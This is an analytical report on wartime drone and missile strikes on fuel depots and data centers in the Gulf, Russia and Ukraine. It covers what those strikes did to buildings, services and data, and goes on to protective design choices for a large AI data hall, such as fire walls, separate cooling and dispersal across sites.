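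| Fire | Tanks lost or damaged | Time until out |
|---|---|---|
| Jeddah, November 2020 | 1 of 13 | about 40 minutes |
| Jeddah, 25 March 2022 | 2 | by the next day |
| Proletarsk, August 2024 | more than 30 of 74 | over two weeks |
| Engels, January 2025 | 9, after two strikes | 5 days for the first fire |
| Feodosia, October 2025 | 11 destroyed, after two strikes | just over 4 days for the first fire |
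| Kuwait airport, 25 March 2026 | unpublished | 58 hours |
| Bahrain, April 2026 | 1 | a few hours |

(The 2022 Jeddah entry comes from Tolba and Hussein (2022), in *Saudi civil defence puts out fires at fuel storage tanks*, the Bahrain entry from Argus, and those for Feodosia, in occupied Crimea, from Petrenko (2025), in *Eleven fuel tanks destroyed in Ukrainian attacks on Feodosiia oil refinery*, and Ukrinform's *Drone attack damages 11 fuel tanks at Feodosia oil depot*.)

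Repeated strikes on many of these depots make it hard to tell how readily fire spreads between tanks. Ukrinform's *Fire at Feodosia oil depot spreads to neighboring tanks* describes tanks burning in the north-west and east of the depot on 5 October 2025, and in the north two days later. But a later Ukrinform report dates a strike to 6 October, so new hits may have started the northern fires. Proletarsk is better evidence, because 22 tanks were already on fire by 20 August, three days before an unconfirmed second strike. Unless the first attack hit far more tanks than anyone reported, most of those 22 caught fire from their neighbours.

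The list over-represents bad fires, as the warehouse cases do. Debris from an intercepted drone started a fire in Fujairah, in the United Arab Emirates, which the authorities contained (MEED's *Fujairah oil facility catches fire from drone debris* (2026)). That fire is known mainly because the port matters to the oil market.

### From tank farms to generator tanks

Generator tanks are less hazardous than tank farms, mainly because they hold much less fuel. The tank hit at Jeddah in 2020 contained about 2,200 times as much diesel as the average Virginia generator would burn in 48 hours, and more than 11 times the whole supply of Enchanted Rock's 500-megawatt site. A fire in a generator tank 2 metres deep would last only about 11 hours, even if the fuel stayed in the tank. Many depots also store petrol or crude oil, which give off flammable vapour, and crude carries the risk of a boilover.

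Dividing the fuel among many tanks also helps if the tanks are far enough apart. If a site has 99 generators, each with its own tank and bund, one fire destroys about 1 per cent of the fuel. Three bulk tanks holding the same fuel would be cheaper to maintain, but one fire could destroy a third of it and the pipes that serve the rest.

The comparison with fuel depots is more useful for the spread of fire. RBC-Ukraine says the Proletarsk tanks could each hold up to 500 cubic metres. If that is right, they were closer in size to a data center's tanks than to Jeddah's, and more than 30 of them were still damaged. Fire could also spread, on a smaller scale, between small tanks that stand in a tight row and share a bund or drain. A data center may not be able to put out a tank fire as quickly as Jeddah did, because Jeddah relied on a firefighting system fixed to the tank and a fire crew who arrived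 within minutes, and few data centers have either for their generators.

In one respect, a tank fire is a bigger problem at a data hall than at the depots, which rarely have a building full of servers beside the tanks. The pool fire in the earlier example would expose a wall 10 metres away to about 15 kilowatts per square metre, and a wall at the code's minimum distance to much more. Thin steel sheeting passes that heat to the insulation behind it. A masonry or concrete wall between the generators and the hall would hold back the heat and stop many of the fragments. Air intakes also need protection, because diesel smoke contains a lot of soot.

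Fragments can also cause damage that is not found on the first day. At Khurais, hundreds of fragments hit pipes, beams, cables and instruments, and Aramco's staff had to survey and scan the equipment before restarting it. A data center's fuel lines are thinner and run close to hot engines. If the grid fails after a strike, the generators start automatically within seconds, before anyone has checked those lines for leaks.

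## What strikes on data centers have done

A strike on a data center can damage the building, interrupt the services its computers provide, and destroy the data stored on them. In 2026 drones and missiles hit data centers in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine, and these three kinds of loss were rarely equally severe. One Ukrainian telecoms company lost a whole site but said it kept its customers connected from others. A Russian site stopped operating completely, although satellite pictures showed damage to only about a third of its building.

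### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a near miss damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said it attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

AWS's notice that month listed structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. It did not describe the structural damage, which could be anything from torn roof sheets to bent columns. It also gave no warhead size, so engineers cannot use the case to check their blast calculations.

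AWS divides its service into regions, and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power and cooling, far enough from the other zones that a local accident should not stop two. The UAE region has three zones. Haranas reports that the Bahrain region was effectively offline by September after damage in more than one zone. A single near miss would not normally affect two zones, so either the first account, which described one near miss, was incomplete or more damage occurred later.

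Losing a zone also strains the others. If three zones share the load equally and one stops, each of the other two has to carry 50 per cent more. They can do this only if they normally run at two thirds of their capacity or less. If a second zone stops, the last one has to carry three times its usual load. This may be why AWS's customers moved their work to other regions, and not just to another zone.

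On 15 September, 198 days after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore access to data and resources that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones. It said most customers had resumed operations in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. AWS said it was still trying to recover resources in the other damaged zones, was working to replace the affected infrastructure, and would give an update in the coming months. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* noted that AWS gave no timeline for recovery.

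News reports of the announcement differ on how much was lost. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) describes several data centers that cannot be restarted. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) limits the loss to Bahrain and a single UAE zone. The passage Haranas quotes is narrower still. It covers only access to data in one zone and does not say that every disk there was destroyed. AWS may have found intact disks but no workable way to reassemble the data on them. The loss is credible because AWS had an interest in not admitting it.

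Data can be lost even when most disks survive, because large files and databases are spread over many machines. Suppose a database is split across ten servers with no copies, and a strike destroys a third of the hall's servers at random. The chance that all ten survive is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2 per cent. If each part has a second copy elsewhere in the same hall, the chance that at least one copy of every part survives is (8/9)¹⁰, or about 31 per cent. A full copy in an undamaged building raises that chance to 100 per cent.

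Real damage is concentrated around the explosion and the fire, so a second copy of a file protects it more than calculated here if it is at the far end of the hall, and less if it is in the next rack. Cloud companies also use schemes that are more efficient than simple copies and can rebuild a file from some of its pieces, as long as no more than a set number are lost.

Copying data out of a damaged site requires working machines, power and a network connection. A petabyte (1,000 terabytes) takes about nine days to send at 10 gigabits per second. Northgate's 40 terabytes at Buncefield would take about nine hours over the same connection. A small customer could move its data out of a damaged zone within a day if its servers still ran, but one with several petabytes needed a much faster connection or a copy made before the strike.

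### Yandex and other Russian sites

Yandex's data center in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, opened in 2014 in a converted part of the Sasta machine-tool plant. Drones struck it on the night of 7–8 October 2026 and started a fire. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026) reports that a NASA fire map showed a blaze there shortly after 2 a.m. and that Yandex confirmed damage to part of the infrastructure. Such maps can confirm the time and place of a fire but not how much of a building burned, because their sensors record the ground in squares hundreds of metres wide.

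Sharper satellite images followed four days later. The Russian outlet Agentstvo compared Airbus images from 12 October with images from a year earlier and found damage to about a third of the building, with soot and apparent holes in the roof, according to 24 Канал's *Повреждена треть здания* (2026). The earlier images make it less likely that the analysts mistook old stains or repairs for strike damage. The estimate is still rough, because soot can settle on undamaged roof sheets.

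The Yandex data center shut down completely, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center in Russia, sparking fire* (2026). On its status page, Yandex listed the cloud zone in Sasovo as fully unavailable and advised customers to move to other zones, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026). The outage also restricted the creation of new virtual machines and databases, possibly because many customers were trying to move at once.

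The effects on the public are harder to establish. Users had trouble that day with the websites of Russian Railways, the classified-advertising company Avito and several news outlets. The property site Cian confirmed that a failure at an infrastructure partner caused its problems. For the others, the timing suggests a link but does not prove one. One customer, the social media scheduling service Postmypost, went down and was back online the same day.

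On the evening of 8 October, Yandex could not yet confirm that the damaged equipment could be restored. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* (2026) describes the complete shutdown as temporary. Both accounts can be true if the undamaged part of the center could restart while the burned part stayed off.

The Sasovo strike could provide important evidence of how attacks affect AI hardware if Yandex ever describes the damage. The company said in 2021 that the site housed two of its three supercomputers, which used Nvidia A100 chips to train the language model YandexGPT. After the strike, it declined to say whether they were damaged. Five years is a long time for such machines, so Yandex may have moved or replaced some of them.

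On 9 October Yandex said a drone strike had disabled "several modules" at its data center in the Kaluga region and interrupted some of its digital services. Construction there began in 2022, so the site is probably closer to a modern data hall than the old factory in Sasovo is. The statement doesn't establish what share of the site was disabled, because a module could be a large hall or a small block of racks, and Yandex has not disclosed how many of the more than 3,800 racks in the original design it had installed. The Insider reported that day that the company had not announced whether it could restore the modules.

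Ukraine also struck a Yandex site in Vladimir and, on 14 October, a data center belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. 24 Канал mentions both strikes but does not describe the damage.

Even confirmed strikes can be hard to recognise in Russian news coverage. The business outlet RBC quoted Yandex as saying that a drone attack had caused the fire in Sasovo. The news agency Interfax published almost the same statement but replaced the mention of a drone attack with "an incident occurred", and the state agency RIA Novosti mentioned only a fire. Anyone counting strikes from the agencies' wording would therefore miss some. Yandex had also blurred four of its cloud data centers on its own maps, so outside analysts need images from other companies.

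### Kyiv's data centers

Russia attacked a series of data centers in Kyiv from 23 September 2026. Some were in office buildings, and several were colocation sites, where customers rent space, power and cooling and install their own servers. The building's owner may back up its own systems thoroughly but have no copy of the data on its customers' servers.

Colocation also makes damaged sites hard to count. NV's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026) lists ten damaged facilities or sets of equipment in Kyiv, mostly by the name of the company affected. The internet provider UTELS had hub equipment in one of the city's data centers, and the hosting company CityHost had some of its servers in one too. Two names on the list may therefore refer to the same building.

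**MiroHost and CityHost.** Drones destroyed the data center that housed the Ukrainian servers of the hosting company MiroHost on 23 September. Its founder, Oleksandr Olshanskyi, said the next day that about 95 per cent of its customers were unaffected because their services ran in Poland and the Czech Republic. About 150 of its 20,000 to 25,000 customers had no copy or could not switch to one, according to InternetUA's *На п'ятий рік війни влаштовувати паніку пізно* (2026). The 95 per cent figure implies that at least 1,000 customers were affected, so the others may have had copies and suffered only a short interruption. These are spoken estimates from Olshanskyi, who had customers to reassure, though he volunteered that some had lost their service.

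CityHost was less well prepared. It said the attack had destroyed some of its equipment and that its staff were trying to set up backups on machines abroad, but it gave no estimate of when they would finish (NV's *Russia strikes data centers again with Kyiv facing internet outages* (2026)). Because it had backups but no second site ready to take over, CityHost still had to find machines, load the data and redirect its customers before they could use the backups.

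Damage to internet connections seems to have been quicker to repair. An internet provider can reroute traffic and replace switches without first recovering anyone's files. The attacks disrupted internet access for 100,000 households, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). A missile hit a center where networks exchange traffic, and the provider Crazy Network said this cut off its subscribers in Kyiv and in the Vinnytsia and Khmelnytskyi regions. Another affected provider, Domonet, expected to restore its service by 9 p.m. on 24 September, and the national regulator said that day that providers were gradually completing emergency repairs.

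**Cosmonova.** Russia hit this company's data center, which was in an office building, on two successive days. A drone attack caused the damage on 25 September, according to 24 Канал's *Дата-центр компании Cosmonova получил повреждения в результате российской атаки* (2026). Cosmonova said that evening that all its customers' data was safe because it kept copies elsewhere. РБК-Україна's *Росіяни ударили по дата-центру Cosmonova* (2026) reported that the company's services were running from reserve sites and might be interrupted.

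The second strike, on 26 September, disabled the core of the network and closed the data center for good. The Village Україна's *Дата-центр Cosmonova більше не працюватиме після атаки РФ* (2026) describes photographs of broken windows, damaged floors, partly destroyed upper storeys and fragment marks on the outside. Army TV and two other television channels lost their signals, and some video players on the website of the public broadcaster Suspilne stopped working. So some services still depended on the building after the first strike, although the company had reserve sites.

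The authorities then restricted access to the building, even for Cosmonova's own specialists. The company could not tell customers what had happened to their equipment there, and it was moving and restoring only part of its services. InternetUA's *Дата-центр Cosmonova зупинив роботу після удару РФ* (2026) also repeats the assurance that all customer data survived, but that assurance appears to come from the statement made after the first strike, so it is weak evidence about data on customers' own servers after the second strike.

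**Datagroup**, a telecoms company, also had a data center in a Kyiv office building, which a strike damaged on 25 September. The company said all its services continued from backup sites, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026).

On 19 October a ballistic missile attack completely destroyed the equipment and infrastructure at one of Datagroup's data centers. The company said that the site was beyond repair, that no employees were hurt and that it had resumed service from backup sites. NV counts this as the second strike on Datagroup's infrastructure but does not say whether both hit the same building, so the building may already have been damaged before the October attack.

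The Parkovyi data center closed permanently on 1 October, after at least two attacks (The Village Україна's *У Києві остаточно зупинив роботу дата-центр «Парковий» через російські обстріли* (2026)). A series of combined strikes had critically damaged its equipment. Its customers' data survived, and the company moved it to reserve sites in the European Union, according to 24 Канал's *Київський дата-центр "Парковий" остаточно знищений після серії російських ударів* (2026).

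The hosting company dline.ua also lost its data center and said it had moved all its services and customer data to backup sites (NV's *Photos show aftermath after Russia destroys another data center in Kyiv* (2026)). Omega Telecom closed its center on 6 October and published pictures of the blast damage. It was still restoring internet access and other connections through reserve sites at the time of the report (NV's *Kyiv Omega Telecom data center shut by Russian strikes* (2026)), so its customers' service was interrupted.

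The table summarises the cases with the most detail. A dash means that the reports do not specify the building or weapon.

| Site and date | Building | Weapon | Damage | Service | Data and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, UAE, 1 March | Cloud data centers | Drones, two direct hits | Structural, power and water damage | Still not fully restored in September | Data held only in one zone unrecoverable |
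| AWS, Bahrain, 1 March | Cloud data center | Drone, near miss | Several zones damaged by September | Region effectively offline in September | Infrastructure to be replaced |
| MiroHost, 23 September | – | Drones | Destroyed | About 95% of customers unaffected | About 150 customers without a usable copy |
| Datagroup, 25 September | Office building | – | Damaged | Continued from backup sites | No loss reported |
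| Cosmonova, 25 September | Office building | Drones | Damaged | Ran from reserve sites, interruptions possible | Data safe, according to the company |
| Cosmonova, 26 September | Office building | – | Upper storeys partly destroyed | Center closed, TV channels off air | Partly moved, customers' equipment uncertain |
| Parkovyi, closed 1 October | – | Combined strikes | Equipment critically damaged | Center closed | Data moved to the EU |
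| Yandex, Sasovo, 8 October | Converted factory | Drones | Fire, about a third of the building | Complete halt | Equipment's fate uncertain |
| Yandex, Kaluga, 9 October | Built from 2022 | Drone | "Several modules" disabled | Some services interrupted | Not announced that day |
| Datagroup, 19 October | – | Ballistic missile | Total loss | Continued from backup sites | Site abandoned |

### Damaged buildings and lost service

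Visible damage does not reliably show how much service stopped. In Sasovo, about a third of the building was visibly damaged, but the whole center stopped operating. Datagroup lost all the equipment at one site but said its services continued. The effect on customers depends on whether another site can do the same work.

The undamaged part of Sasovo may have stopped because the power was cut for fire crews, who usually want it off before they spray water near electrical equipment. Smoke may also have spread through the halls, or the fire may have damaged power or cooling equipment that the whole site shared. Yandex has not said which of these causes was responsible. The cause greatly affects repair time, because staff can reverse a precautionary shutdown in days if the servers are clean, but replacing burned electrical equipment can take many months.

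A permanent closure also does not prove that a site's frame failed. A company in Kyiv has to consider whether a repaired building would be hit again, and if the site is in an office block, the company may not own the building. Some of these sites might have reopened in peacetime. AWS's choice to replace infrastructure does not prove structural damage either, because removing contaminated equipment can be cheaper than testing and cleaning it, even where the walls and roof are sound.

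The office buildings are weak evidence about how steel halls behave. Multi-storey offices generally have heavy floors and many internal walls, which can confine an explosion to a few storeys, but the floors can also fall on equipment below. Cosmonova's upper storeys were partly destroyed, and a single-storey steel hall has no upper storeys. Neither that damage nor Datagroup's in September is a good guide to how far a roof collapse would spread in a steel hall.

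The AWS and Yandex sites are more like large AI data halls, although the reports do not describe their frames. Kaluga would probably be the best comparison because it is recent and only part of it stopped. Solid walls, distance or only separate electrical circuits may have isolated its damaged modules from the others. A site plan and a list of the failed equipment would show which, but an operator has good reason not to publish either during a war.

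### Drones, missiles and repeated strikes

Datagroup is the only company that reported limited damage from one attack and total loss from a later ballistic missile attack. A heavier warhead could explain the difference, but the second attack may also have involved more than one missile, hit closer to the equipment or struck a building that was already damaged. The Ukrainian reports do not name the weapon used in September, so the two attacks do not provide a clear comparison between a drone and a missile.

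The other cases do not suggest that the class of weapon decides the outcome. Drones destroyed MiroHost's center and halted Sasovo, but Cosmonova could still run from reserve sites after the first drone strike. As with the Wildberries warehouses, fire, layout and distance from the explosion could matter more than explosive mass. With about ten usable cases and few known warheads, this record cannot provide a reliable damage rate for either class.

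Repeated strikes are just as hard to interpret. Cosmonova's center closed after its second hit and Parkovyi's after at least two, while MiroHost lost its center in a single night of attacks. The first explosion may have made the second more damaging, as it may have done at the Kotovsk warehouse, or the second may have hit a more vulnerable part of the building. Engineers would need to survey the damage between strikes to tell which explanation is right, and Cosmonova had about a day to do that.

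Like the lists of warehouse and depot fires, this one over-represents heavy losses, because a company has to tell its customers to move when it closes a site but can stay silent about a few broken windows.

### What customers lost

Most of the Kyiv companies reported that customer data survived, even where the building was destroyed. The most likely reason is that they had prepared. Ukraine was in its fifth year of full-scale war, and Olshanskyi said most large operators had reserve capacity, mainly in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Gulf cities had far less recent experience of strikes, and some AWS customers had kept their data in only one zone.

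The difference between AWS and the Kyiv companies is smaller than it looks. AWS said most of its customers had also recovered elsewhere, and neither AWS nor the Kyiv companies published a full count of those who lost data. MiroHost's rough figure of 150 is unusually specific. "All customer data" may also mean only the data a company had agreed to back up, which would exclude data on servers that customers owned and managed themselves.

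Users can lose service even when no data is lost, as happened to the television channels that relied on Cosmonova's building. Restoring the channels required another site to receive, process and send the signal, as well as copies of the programmes. The wait for customers depends mostly on whether the second site is already running, whether it has enough capacity and whether someone has tested switching to it.

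Capacity is a particular problem for AI work. Even a very large trained model takes up only a few terabytes, so a company can store a copy cheaply, but it needs thousands of specialised chips to continue a large training run. If the only suitable machines were in the damaged hall, a company with an intact backup still has its model but cannot continue training it until it finds others. Justin Copie, the head of an AWS partner company, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity is. He has a stake in Amazon's building plans, but a shortage would lengthen the wait for any owner trying to replace an AI hall quickly.

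## What this means for a large AI data hall

The owner of an AI data hall can lose a few racks or all of them to one warhead, depending largely on how the designer divided the building and its services. The example here is an invented single-storey hall, 200 metres long, 100 wide and 12 high, with a steel frame and light cladding. Its floor area of 20,000 square metres is about twice the historical average that the Council on Foreign Relations gives for data centers. It houses 400 AI racks of 120 kilowatts each, or 48 megawatts. At McGlocklin's price of $3 million per rack, the racks cost $1.2 billion.

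That price is realistic. The one-gigawatt first phase of a planned AI campus in the United Arab Emirates costs $30 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). At the same rate, 48 megawatts would cost $1.44 billion, including the building.

### One hit, three outcomes

The figures for this hall are illustrations, not predictions. Suppose one warhead explodes in the hall and brings down an internal column. The frames stand 10 metres apart, with columns every 25 metres across the hall, so a 20 by 50 metre area of roof loses its support. If everything beneath it is ruined, the owner loses 1,000 square metres of floor and, assuming the racks are spread evenly, 20 racks.

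A fire can greatly increase the loss. In an undivided hall, an unchecked fire destroys all 400 racks. Three fire walls would divide the hall into four compartments of 50 by 100 metres, and a fire confined to one compartment would destroy 100 racks.

| Outcome | Floor lost | Racks lost | Price of racks | Service stopped, one cooling loop | Service stopped, four loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local damage only | 5% | 20 | $60 million | 100% | 25% |
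| Fire held in one compartment | 25% | 100 | $300 million | 100% | 25% |
| Fire in an undivided hall | 100% | 400 | $1.2 billion | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns show the first minutes after the hit, assuming that the explosion breaks the cooling pipes near it, nobody has closed a valve, and the rest of the hall still has power. With one shared loop, customers lose all the hall's computing capacity whether the owner has lost 20 racks or 400, because any surviving racks must shut down before they overheat. Once staff isolate the break and refill the loop, 95 per cent of the racks can restart after local damage and 75 per cent after the contained fire. With four loops, three quarters of the hall keeps running throughout.

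Losing a quarter of the hall's capacity can mean losing more than a quarter of its work. A training run that used all 400 racks stops and, if the software allows it, resumes from its last checkpoint on the remaining 300. If the work divides evenly, a run with 60 days left would then need 80.

These assumptions favour the divided hall. Smoke may get past the walls, and fire crews may want the power off throughout the building, as they may have done at Sasovo. If the hit is equally likely anywhere along the hall, the 20-metre length of damage also has about a 30 per cent chance of reaching one of the three dividing walls.

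Fire walls would still be worth having. If one hit in three started a fire that crews could not stop, the average loss would be about 37 per cent of an undivided hall and 12 per cent of a divided one. If the fire also got through every wall that the damage touched, the average loss in the divided hall would rise only to about 14 per cent.

### What protective measures can do

Nobody has published a test of a complete data hall with and without these measures, so the table gives engineering judgements. "Drone" means a warhead of tens of kilograms, and "heavy missile" means a warhead of several hundred kilograms.

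| Measure | Against a drone | Against a heavy missile | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire walls | Likely to hold beyond the immediate damage | May crack or fall | Smoke, doors and cable openings |
| Separate cooling and power | Limits the outage | Limits the outage | Does not save the racks that were hit |
| Space between buildings | Stops fire from crossing | Stops fire from crossing, but cladding may fail | Shared grid and network connections |
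| Concrete round outdoor plant | Stops most fragments | Helps with a near miss | Coolers need open air |
| Sacrificial screen over a roof | Keeps the explosion off the roof | Little effect | Needs a strong roof beneath it |
| Concrete roof | Stops fragments, may crack locally | Likely to fail in a direct hit | More weight can fall |
| Burial | Strong protection | Strong only if deep | Surface equipment stays exposed |
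| Several sites | Limits the loss to one site | Limits the loss to one site | Needs spare chips elsewhere |

### Fire walls and separate services

A fire wall has to stay up when the roof beside it collapses. Designers therefore let it stand on its own or attach it to the frame with connections that release in a fire. Builders also have to seal every opening in it for cables, pipes and ducts. Its rating, usually two to four hours, comes from a furnace test on an undamaged wall, so it is a poor guide to how long a wall already bent by an explosion would resist fire.

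Warhead size makes a large difference. Suppose a charge explodes 25 metres from a precast concrete fire wall that weighs 360 kilograms per square metre and yields at 5 kPa after bending 5 centimetres. The standard blast curves give a reflected impulse of roughly 190 kPa-milliseconds for 20 kilograms of TNT and 950 for 225 kilograms. Because the energy grows with the square of the impulse, the wall has to absorb about 50 joules per square metre from the smaller charge and 1,250 from the larger. In a mass-on-a-spring model, the wall bends about 3 centimetres and springs back after the smaller blast, but bends about 28 centimetres under the larger one. Bending that far would open gaps around cables and doors even if the wall stayed upright. Reflections and trapped gas inside a real hall would increase both loads.

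The fire walls are cheap compared with what they protect. Three walls, each 100 metres long and 12 metres high, have a total area of 3,600 square metres and would cost $1.8 million at an assumed $500 per square metre, less than the price of one rack. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which covers security in general, argues that protective features are simpler and cheaper when the owner includes them from the start. This is true of fire walls, because adding one to a working hall means cutting through pipes, cable trays and rows of machines.

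Four cooling plants cost more than one because each needs its own spare chiller. If the hall requires twelve 4-megawatt chillers, a single plant with one spare has 13, while four plants with three working chillers and one spare each have 16 in total, or 23 per cent more. Separate power supplies also need duplicate switchgear and batteries. Separation reduces the outage from a drone or missile strike if one explosion cannot reach two plants, but it does not protect the racks under a collapsing roof.

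### Space between buildings

A wide gap can stop a fire from spreading between halls. British designers commonly assume that the face of a burning building radiates 84 or 168 kilowatts per square metre, depending on how much there is to burn. They space buildings so that a neighbouring building receives no more than 12.6 kilowatts per square metre, roughly the level at which a spark can ignite heated wood. If one whole 200-metre side of the invented hall burned, the gap would need to be about 40 to 70 metres under these assumptions. Non-combustible outer walls would allow a smaller gap.

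The same gap gives less protection from blast. At 50 metres, 50 kilograms of TNT bends light cladding, and 500 kilograms can tear it off. Fragments fly even farther. Wider spacing uses more land and cable but hardly slows the computers, because a signal crosses 100 metres of optical fibre in about half a microsecond.

Buildings far apart may still share a substation, water main or network connection. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, by two scholars at the US Naval War College, stresses data centers' dependence on local power, water and data links. Splitting a campus into ten buildings limits the spread of fire between them, but a failure of the shared power supply can still stop all ten.

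### Concrete round the outdoor plant

Ukraine's power grid operators have the most experience of protecting outdoor equipment under attack. *Иллюзия защиты* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, describes three levels of protection. Level one is mainly gabions (wire baskets filled with sand or stone), which shield equipment from nearby explosions. Level two is a reinforced concrete shelter around a transformer. Level three is a massive structure meant to survive a direct hit by a large missile.

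Officials and outside experts disagree about how well level two works. Energy minister Denys Shmyhal said in August that Ukraine's protection helps even after ballistic missile hits, cutting repairs from months to a week, according to ZN.UA's *Допомагає навіть після прильоту балістики* (2026). The experts in Focus answered that level two does not save equipment from ballistic missiles. Both could be right if a shelter fails to stop the missile but confines the damage to parts that crews can replace quickly. Neither side has published a list of the sites hit and the time each repair took.

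h.ua's *З вересня Росія завдала понад 350 ударів по українській енергетиці* (2026), a news summary, reports the minister's statement that 235 transformers had level-two protection by late October and that a ballistic missile had hit a protected site only once in six months. One hit is too few to establish how well the shelters survive. The low number may also reflect Russia's choice of targets. Serhiy Nahornyak, a member of parliament's energy committee, says Russia now targets transformers that have only gabions, according to Texty.org.ua's *Лише третина трансформаторів у саркофагах* (2026). Shelters that attackers avoid help their owners but may shift the damage to others.

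Unprotected or lightly protected equipment has been heavily damaged. LB.ua (2026) reports that Russia hit more than 800 pieces of energy equipment between September and the end of October, of which 350 were lost. These figures include generating equipment as well as transformers, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate for gabions.

Published prices for concrete shelters vary a great deal. NV's *Price of concrete shelter for Kyiv power site surges to $10M* reports that the cost of protecting one grid site near Kyiv rose from $2.11 million in the 2025 contract to $10 million in a 2026 estimate. Nahornyak, who is challenging the increase, calls the shelter a simple standard structure. The final cost is unclear, but even $10 million is less than 1 per cent of the price of the racks in the invented hall.

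Building shelters during a war is slow and dangerous. In October, Ukraine's work to protect 601 infrastructure sites was 72 per cent complete, according to h.ua's *Завершення та розширення захисту інфраструктури потребує ще близько 60 млрд грн* (2026). About 500 strikes had hit construction sites, injuring about 40 builders. In the Kyiv region, contractors had finished none of 26 planned shelters by mid-November, according to Focus's *Мільярди освоїли, а захист не побудували* (2026).

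A data hall's owner could put transformers, pumps and switchgear in similar shelters, but not the coolers, because they need too much air. Removing 48 megawatts of heat with air that warms by 10 degrees takes more than 4,000 cubic metres of air a second. Concrete walls with wide openings can stop many fragments from the side, but they leave the coolers exposed from above.

Anti-drone nets and metal barriers are cheaper, and some Russian facilities use them. But many such defences cannot guarantee safety from explosions or debris, according to a leaked document from the oil company Rosneft. This is credible because Rosneft has every reason to want them to work. Some Russian data centers have begun protecting their outdoor equipment, according to The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*. A decree issued in late August lets the Russian government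 temporarily take over critical infrastructure whose owners do not protect it adequately.

### Stronger and sacrificial roofs

A sacrificial roof is a screen above the real roof, meant to set off a warhead before it reaches the building. According to h.ua, Shmyhal considers structures with this kind of rigid screen the most effective protection for energy sites. A gap of several metres below the screen keeps the warhead from exploding against the equipment and spreads the fragments over a wider area.

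A screen needs a concrete roof below it, because a screen over an ordinary light roof is not enough protection. Six metres from 20 kilograms of TNT, the blast pressure still exceeds 100 kPa, while a light warehouse roof may be designed for only 0.6 kPa. Together, the screen and concrete roof offer reasonable protection against a small drone, but the owner has to support the weight of both and keep the screen from blocking smoke vents or rooftop coolers.

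A one-metre-thick concrete roof, meant to withstand a heavy missile, would weigh about 2.4 tonnes per square metre, 160 times as much as light sheeting and purlins. In the invented hall, each internal column would carry 600 tonnes of roof instead of about 4, and large columnless spans would no longer be practical. Even this thickness might not stop a fast ballistic missile. An owner could more easily build a small reinforced room for network equipment and stored data than a reinforced roof over all 20,000 square metres.

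### Burial, dispersal and the UAE campus

The largest known redesign is in the UAE. The original plan put 5 gigawatts of AI computing on one campus of 10 square miles (26 square kilometres). After Iran's attacks, officials began revising the plan, according to six people who spoke to Reuters. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country, and officials were considering building some underground. The data centres holding the most sensitive data might go inside mountains. Other likely changes include blast-resistant concrete, extra backup power and cooling, and air defences.

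Two of the sources said the first phase was expected to go ahead with modifications. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and completion dates. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review. The anonymous sources include a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Their account is good evidence that officials are considering the changes, but not that the changes will be made.

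Cawley (2026), in *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed*, reports that Russia is considering camouflaging its data centers and might also move them underground. Camouflage may make a site harder to recognise, but it doesn't strengthen the building. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes data centers as costly to conceal.

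Earth and rock protect the racks very well from blast and fragments. Ukraine's grid operator has built three underground buildings for the equipment that controls its substations, and Nahornyak says all three have worked well. But that equipment is small and gives off little heat. A 48-megawatt underground hall would still need coolers, power connections and usually generators at the surface. Burial can save the chips and data, but the service may still stop unless the owner also protects or duplicates the surface plant.

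Ukrainian officials estimated that moving some infrastructure underground would take one and a half to two years and a lot of money, according to h.ua's *Україна будує захист на 607 об'єктах критичної інфраструктури* (2026). Jet drones and ballistic missiles can also make older protective designs less effective, according to the same summary. Meduza describes data centers in former Cold War shelters as an exception to the general vulnerability of data centers. Reusing such sites avoids much of the digging, but few old bunkers or mines have enough space, power and cooling for a large AI hall.

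A company with several sites can keep operating after the total loss of one building, whatever hit it. If the owner splits the 400 racks equally among four distant sites, the complete loss of one site leaves 75 per cent of the capacity. To keep the full capacity of 400 racks after that loss, each site would need 133 racks. The extra racks would cost about $400 million, more than 200 times the assumed cost of the three fire walls.

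Wildberries' dispersed warehouses work largely independently, so losing one does not stop the others, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia can rebuild Wildberries warehouses* (2026). The article argues that smaller warehouses would make the business uneconomic. Meduza reports that management nevertheless decided to spread its stock over smaller buildings, presumably because repeated losses had made large ones less economic.

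Distance between sites matters more to AI training than to a warehouse. Exchanging 2 terabytes of updates between sites takes about 40 seconds at 400 gigabits per second and 1.6 seconds at 10 terabits per second. These delays can be acceptable if the software exchanges updates rarely, but not if it does so every few seconds. Answering users' questions is easier to divide among sites, because each can run its own copy of the model.

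In 2022, Ukraine moved government data to foreign servers, which removed the risk from missiles at home but made access depend on network links that the war could disrupt, according to the Atlantic Council (2026). A company with its main computers abroad may therefore want a small local copy of its most important services.

### Repairing the building and replacing the equipment

The steel shell may be ready long before the equipment that goes inside it. The times below are rough estimates based on ordinary construction and on equipment lead times in the mid-2020s. They exclude delays from the investigation, insurance negotiations and any further attacks.

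| Work | Approximate time |
|---|---|
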